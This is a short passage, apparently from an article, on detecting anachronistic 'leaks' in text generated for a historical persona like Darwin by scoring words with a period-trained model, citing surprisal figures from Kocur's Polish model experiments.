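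A developer could also combine the two, using a modern model to write Darwin's replies and a period-trained model to flag words to which it assigns unusually low probability. Kocur's results suggest that this would catch only some leaks. The largest Polish model gave the abbreviation for Stalin's secret police a very high surprisal of 8.17 bits per byte. It gave the Polish for "second world war" only 0.73, because each word in the phrase was ordinary in 1900.
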